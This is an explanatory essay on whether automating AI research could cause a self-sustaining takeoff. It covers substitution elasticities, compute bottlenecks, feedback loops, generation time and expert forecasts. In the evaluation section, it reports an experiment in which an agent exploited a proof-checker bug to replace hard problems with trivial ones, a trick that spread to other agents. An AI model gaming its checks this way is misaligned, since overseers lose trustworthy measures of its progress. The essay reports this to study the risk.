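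Their main calculation gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. Their alternative calculation gives −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The results differ because the calculations measure computing power differently. The main calculation counts operations. These became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of them per employee, as one would expect if computing power could replace researchers. The alternative calculation counts experiments almost as large as the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, yet companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers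 can't do without them.

If the elasticity is above 1, acceleration still requires λ/β to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1 and labour and computing power have equal weight, λ/2 must exceed β, so progress slows down even in the case where β is 0.5. If it is below 1, acceleration sustains itself only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

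Whitfill and Wu's data aren't enough to determine which of the two results is right. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They also assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't change the estimated elasticity, but the estimate would be wrong if the true ratio rose or fell over time.

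Digital researchers might get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many, though that would be a one-time gain. To sustain acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI could keep speeding both up.

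Faster AI research might not lead to takeoff, because many algorithmic improvements work best in large models. If that is a general feature of good algorithms, capability would eventually stop rising when training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that companies found these improvements because they were building large models. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could look for improvements that suit smaller models.

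Agents also seem to run out of ideas. In a METR test from July 2026, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements by human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. Newer models may make progress for longer, but running more copies of the same agent would add little.

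### Chips, revenue and other industries

These models hold the supply of chips fixed because factories take years to build. Over longer periods, AI could also increase the supply. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field of research can benefit another, as when better software helps to design better chips, and higher economic output can pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated too.

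Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own, but if higher revenue bought enough chips and data to contribute another 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. The economic loop already operates inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. However, outside investors still provide much of the money these companies spend, so investors' expectations can strengthen or break the loop regardless of how good the models are.

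A loop that includes factories is also slower. It could produce a takeoff over several years, but not one over a few weeks.

### Other things that could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks. Two have already come up: research gets harder, and models may be unable to invent new concepts. The others are a shortage of training data, rising demands for money and natural resources, limits of neural networks, the difficulty of evaluating very capable systems, and deliberate slowdown. For each, they name something that could counteract it, and they consider it an open question which effect would be stronger.

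They expect that the increasing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly, because a company could quickly run 20 times as many artificial researchers. With λ at 0.6, that would make research about six times as fast. But if β is 0.5 and the number of researchers then stays the same, the pace returns to its old level once efficiency has risen about 36-fold. Offsetting the increasing difficulty would require the number of researchers to keep growing.

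Evaluation may be a more serious problem. AI systems that improve themselves need fast, accurate tests of their progress, and people may no longer be able to judge answers that are better than their own. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Some agents warned the others and eventually organised a boycott. If no agents objected in a self-improvement loop, scores could rise faster and faster without any progress in the research.

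Data shortages look easier to overcome. Models that train repeatedly on their own raw output can stop improving or get worse. But a model can reason at length to produce better answers than it would give immediately, then train on the best of them. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero used a similar method to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go. Training this way works best when a computer can check how good the answers are, so the problem of evaluation remains.

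People may also decide to slow AI down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But competition between companies and countries discourages them from slowing down.

### Which digital advantages the models count

No model of takeoff includes all the advantages of digital agents. The table shows the main differences.

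| Model | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's equation with automated researchers | More copies on the same chips; the parallel penalty | Smarter copies; computing power for experiments |
| Whitfill and Wu | More copies; computing power for experiments | Smarter copies |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Smarter models; in longer versions, copies, experiments, data and revenue | Any separate effect of speed |
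| Tadepalli | More copies; a growing range of tasks | Computing power for training and experiments |
| Davidson and colleagues | More copies; progress in other fields; reinvested output | Intelligence beyond the human level |
| Ord | The time each generation takes | The source of each improvement |

Some advantages speed up research without making acceleration more likely to sustain itself. Working around the clock, for example, multiplies research input by about four, but only once. It leaves λ and β unchanged, so it doesn't affect whether each doubling is faster or slower than the last.

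Extra speed could matter more than extra copies, because the parallel penalty doesn't apply to it. Most of these models ignore this difference and treat a copy that works twice as fast as two copies. If every gain in efficiency went into speed, research would accelerate whenever β was below 1. With β at 0.75, each doubling would take 16% less time than the last, instead of 11% more. This is an upper limit on the acceleration, because chips can't keep converting efficiency into speed and fast researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

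Probably the most important omission from models based on efficiency is that AI could also become smarter. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could work on becoming smarter whenever that brought greater gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves that four strong players had suggested. If research is like that, a slightly better model could contribute more than a great many extra copies.

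### How fast takeoff could be

Self-sustaining acceleration needn't be fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, so algorithms may have at least that much room to improve. The table shows how long a 100,000-fold gain would take if λ is 0.6.

| Time for the first doubling | β = 0.5, progress accelerates | β = 0.75, progress slows |
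|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5.1 years | 21 years |
| Five weeks | 1.0 years | 4.2 years |

At a constant pace of one doubling every six months, the same gain would take 8.3 years. If automation made research five times as fast at the start, even a loop that was slowing down would achieve that gain in half the time. The initial speed-up is one of the main inputs to a model by Davidson and Houlden, along with the returns to research, the parallel penalty and the distance to the limits of software. People debating whether λ/β is above or below 1 can miss how much the outcome depends on the other three.

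Ord adds that progress is also limited by the time needed to complete one round of improvement, which he calls the generation time. In equations like Jones's, every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a new model can't help until someone has trained it. Suppose a system's gain in each generation equals the square of its ability at the start, and a generation takes 100 days. If its ability starts at 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after 500 days. If improvement were continuous, its ability would become infinite after 100 days.

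Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each generation shrinks toward zero fast enough. That seems very unlikely for training runs, let alone chip factories. But a 3.3-million-fold gain in under a year and a half would still be an extremely fast takeoff, so we learn little about how dangerous or disruptive finite growth would be by ruling out infinite growth.

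### Where the experts disagree

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes one of the strongest cases for a fast transition. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends let the number of AIs doing research grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI research will accelerate without more chips.

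Their forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade doesn't require that acceleration. By their calculation, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or roughly double each year. Once AI matches human researchers, effort grows fivefold each year even in their conservative scenario. The forecast could therefore hold even if research effort grows much more slowly than they expect, but it is less secure if physical experiments hold most fields back. They reply that abundant AI labour could design better experiments, reuse old data and run more simulations.

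In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could continue for long enough, arguing that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that physical limits eventually apply. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions another critic, the AI researcher François Chollet, who expects constraints or diminishing returns to prevent a rapid rise. These are good arguments against endless growth but weaker ones against a burst that ends after a 100,000-fold gain, because growth can be explosive for a few years and then level off.

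People who expect a takeoff also disagree about whether it would be local, meaning that one project would leave the rest of the world behind. In a 2008 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might pull ahead very quickly. Robin Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations across many organisations. These organisations would trade with and learn from one another, so the whole economy would speed up together.

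Evidence about how AI improves mostly supports Hanson, since algorithmic progress has come largely from small changes that add up. But a few companies now make many of those changes and keep them secret. Faster progress also increases the advantage from a given head start. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company six months ahead has a 3.2-fold advantage, and if it grows a hundredfold, the advantage is tenfold. A takeoff could therefore be fairly local even if no single discovery caused it.

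Forecasts vary widely too. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Clark's forecast is about automation, which could happen without self-sustaining acceleration.

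In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where computers can check proofs and research needs no laboratory.

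Ege Erdil was more doubtful in a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.
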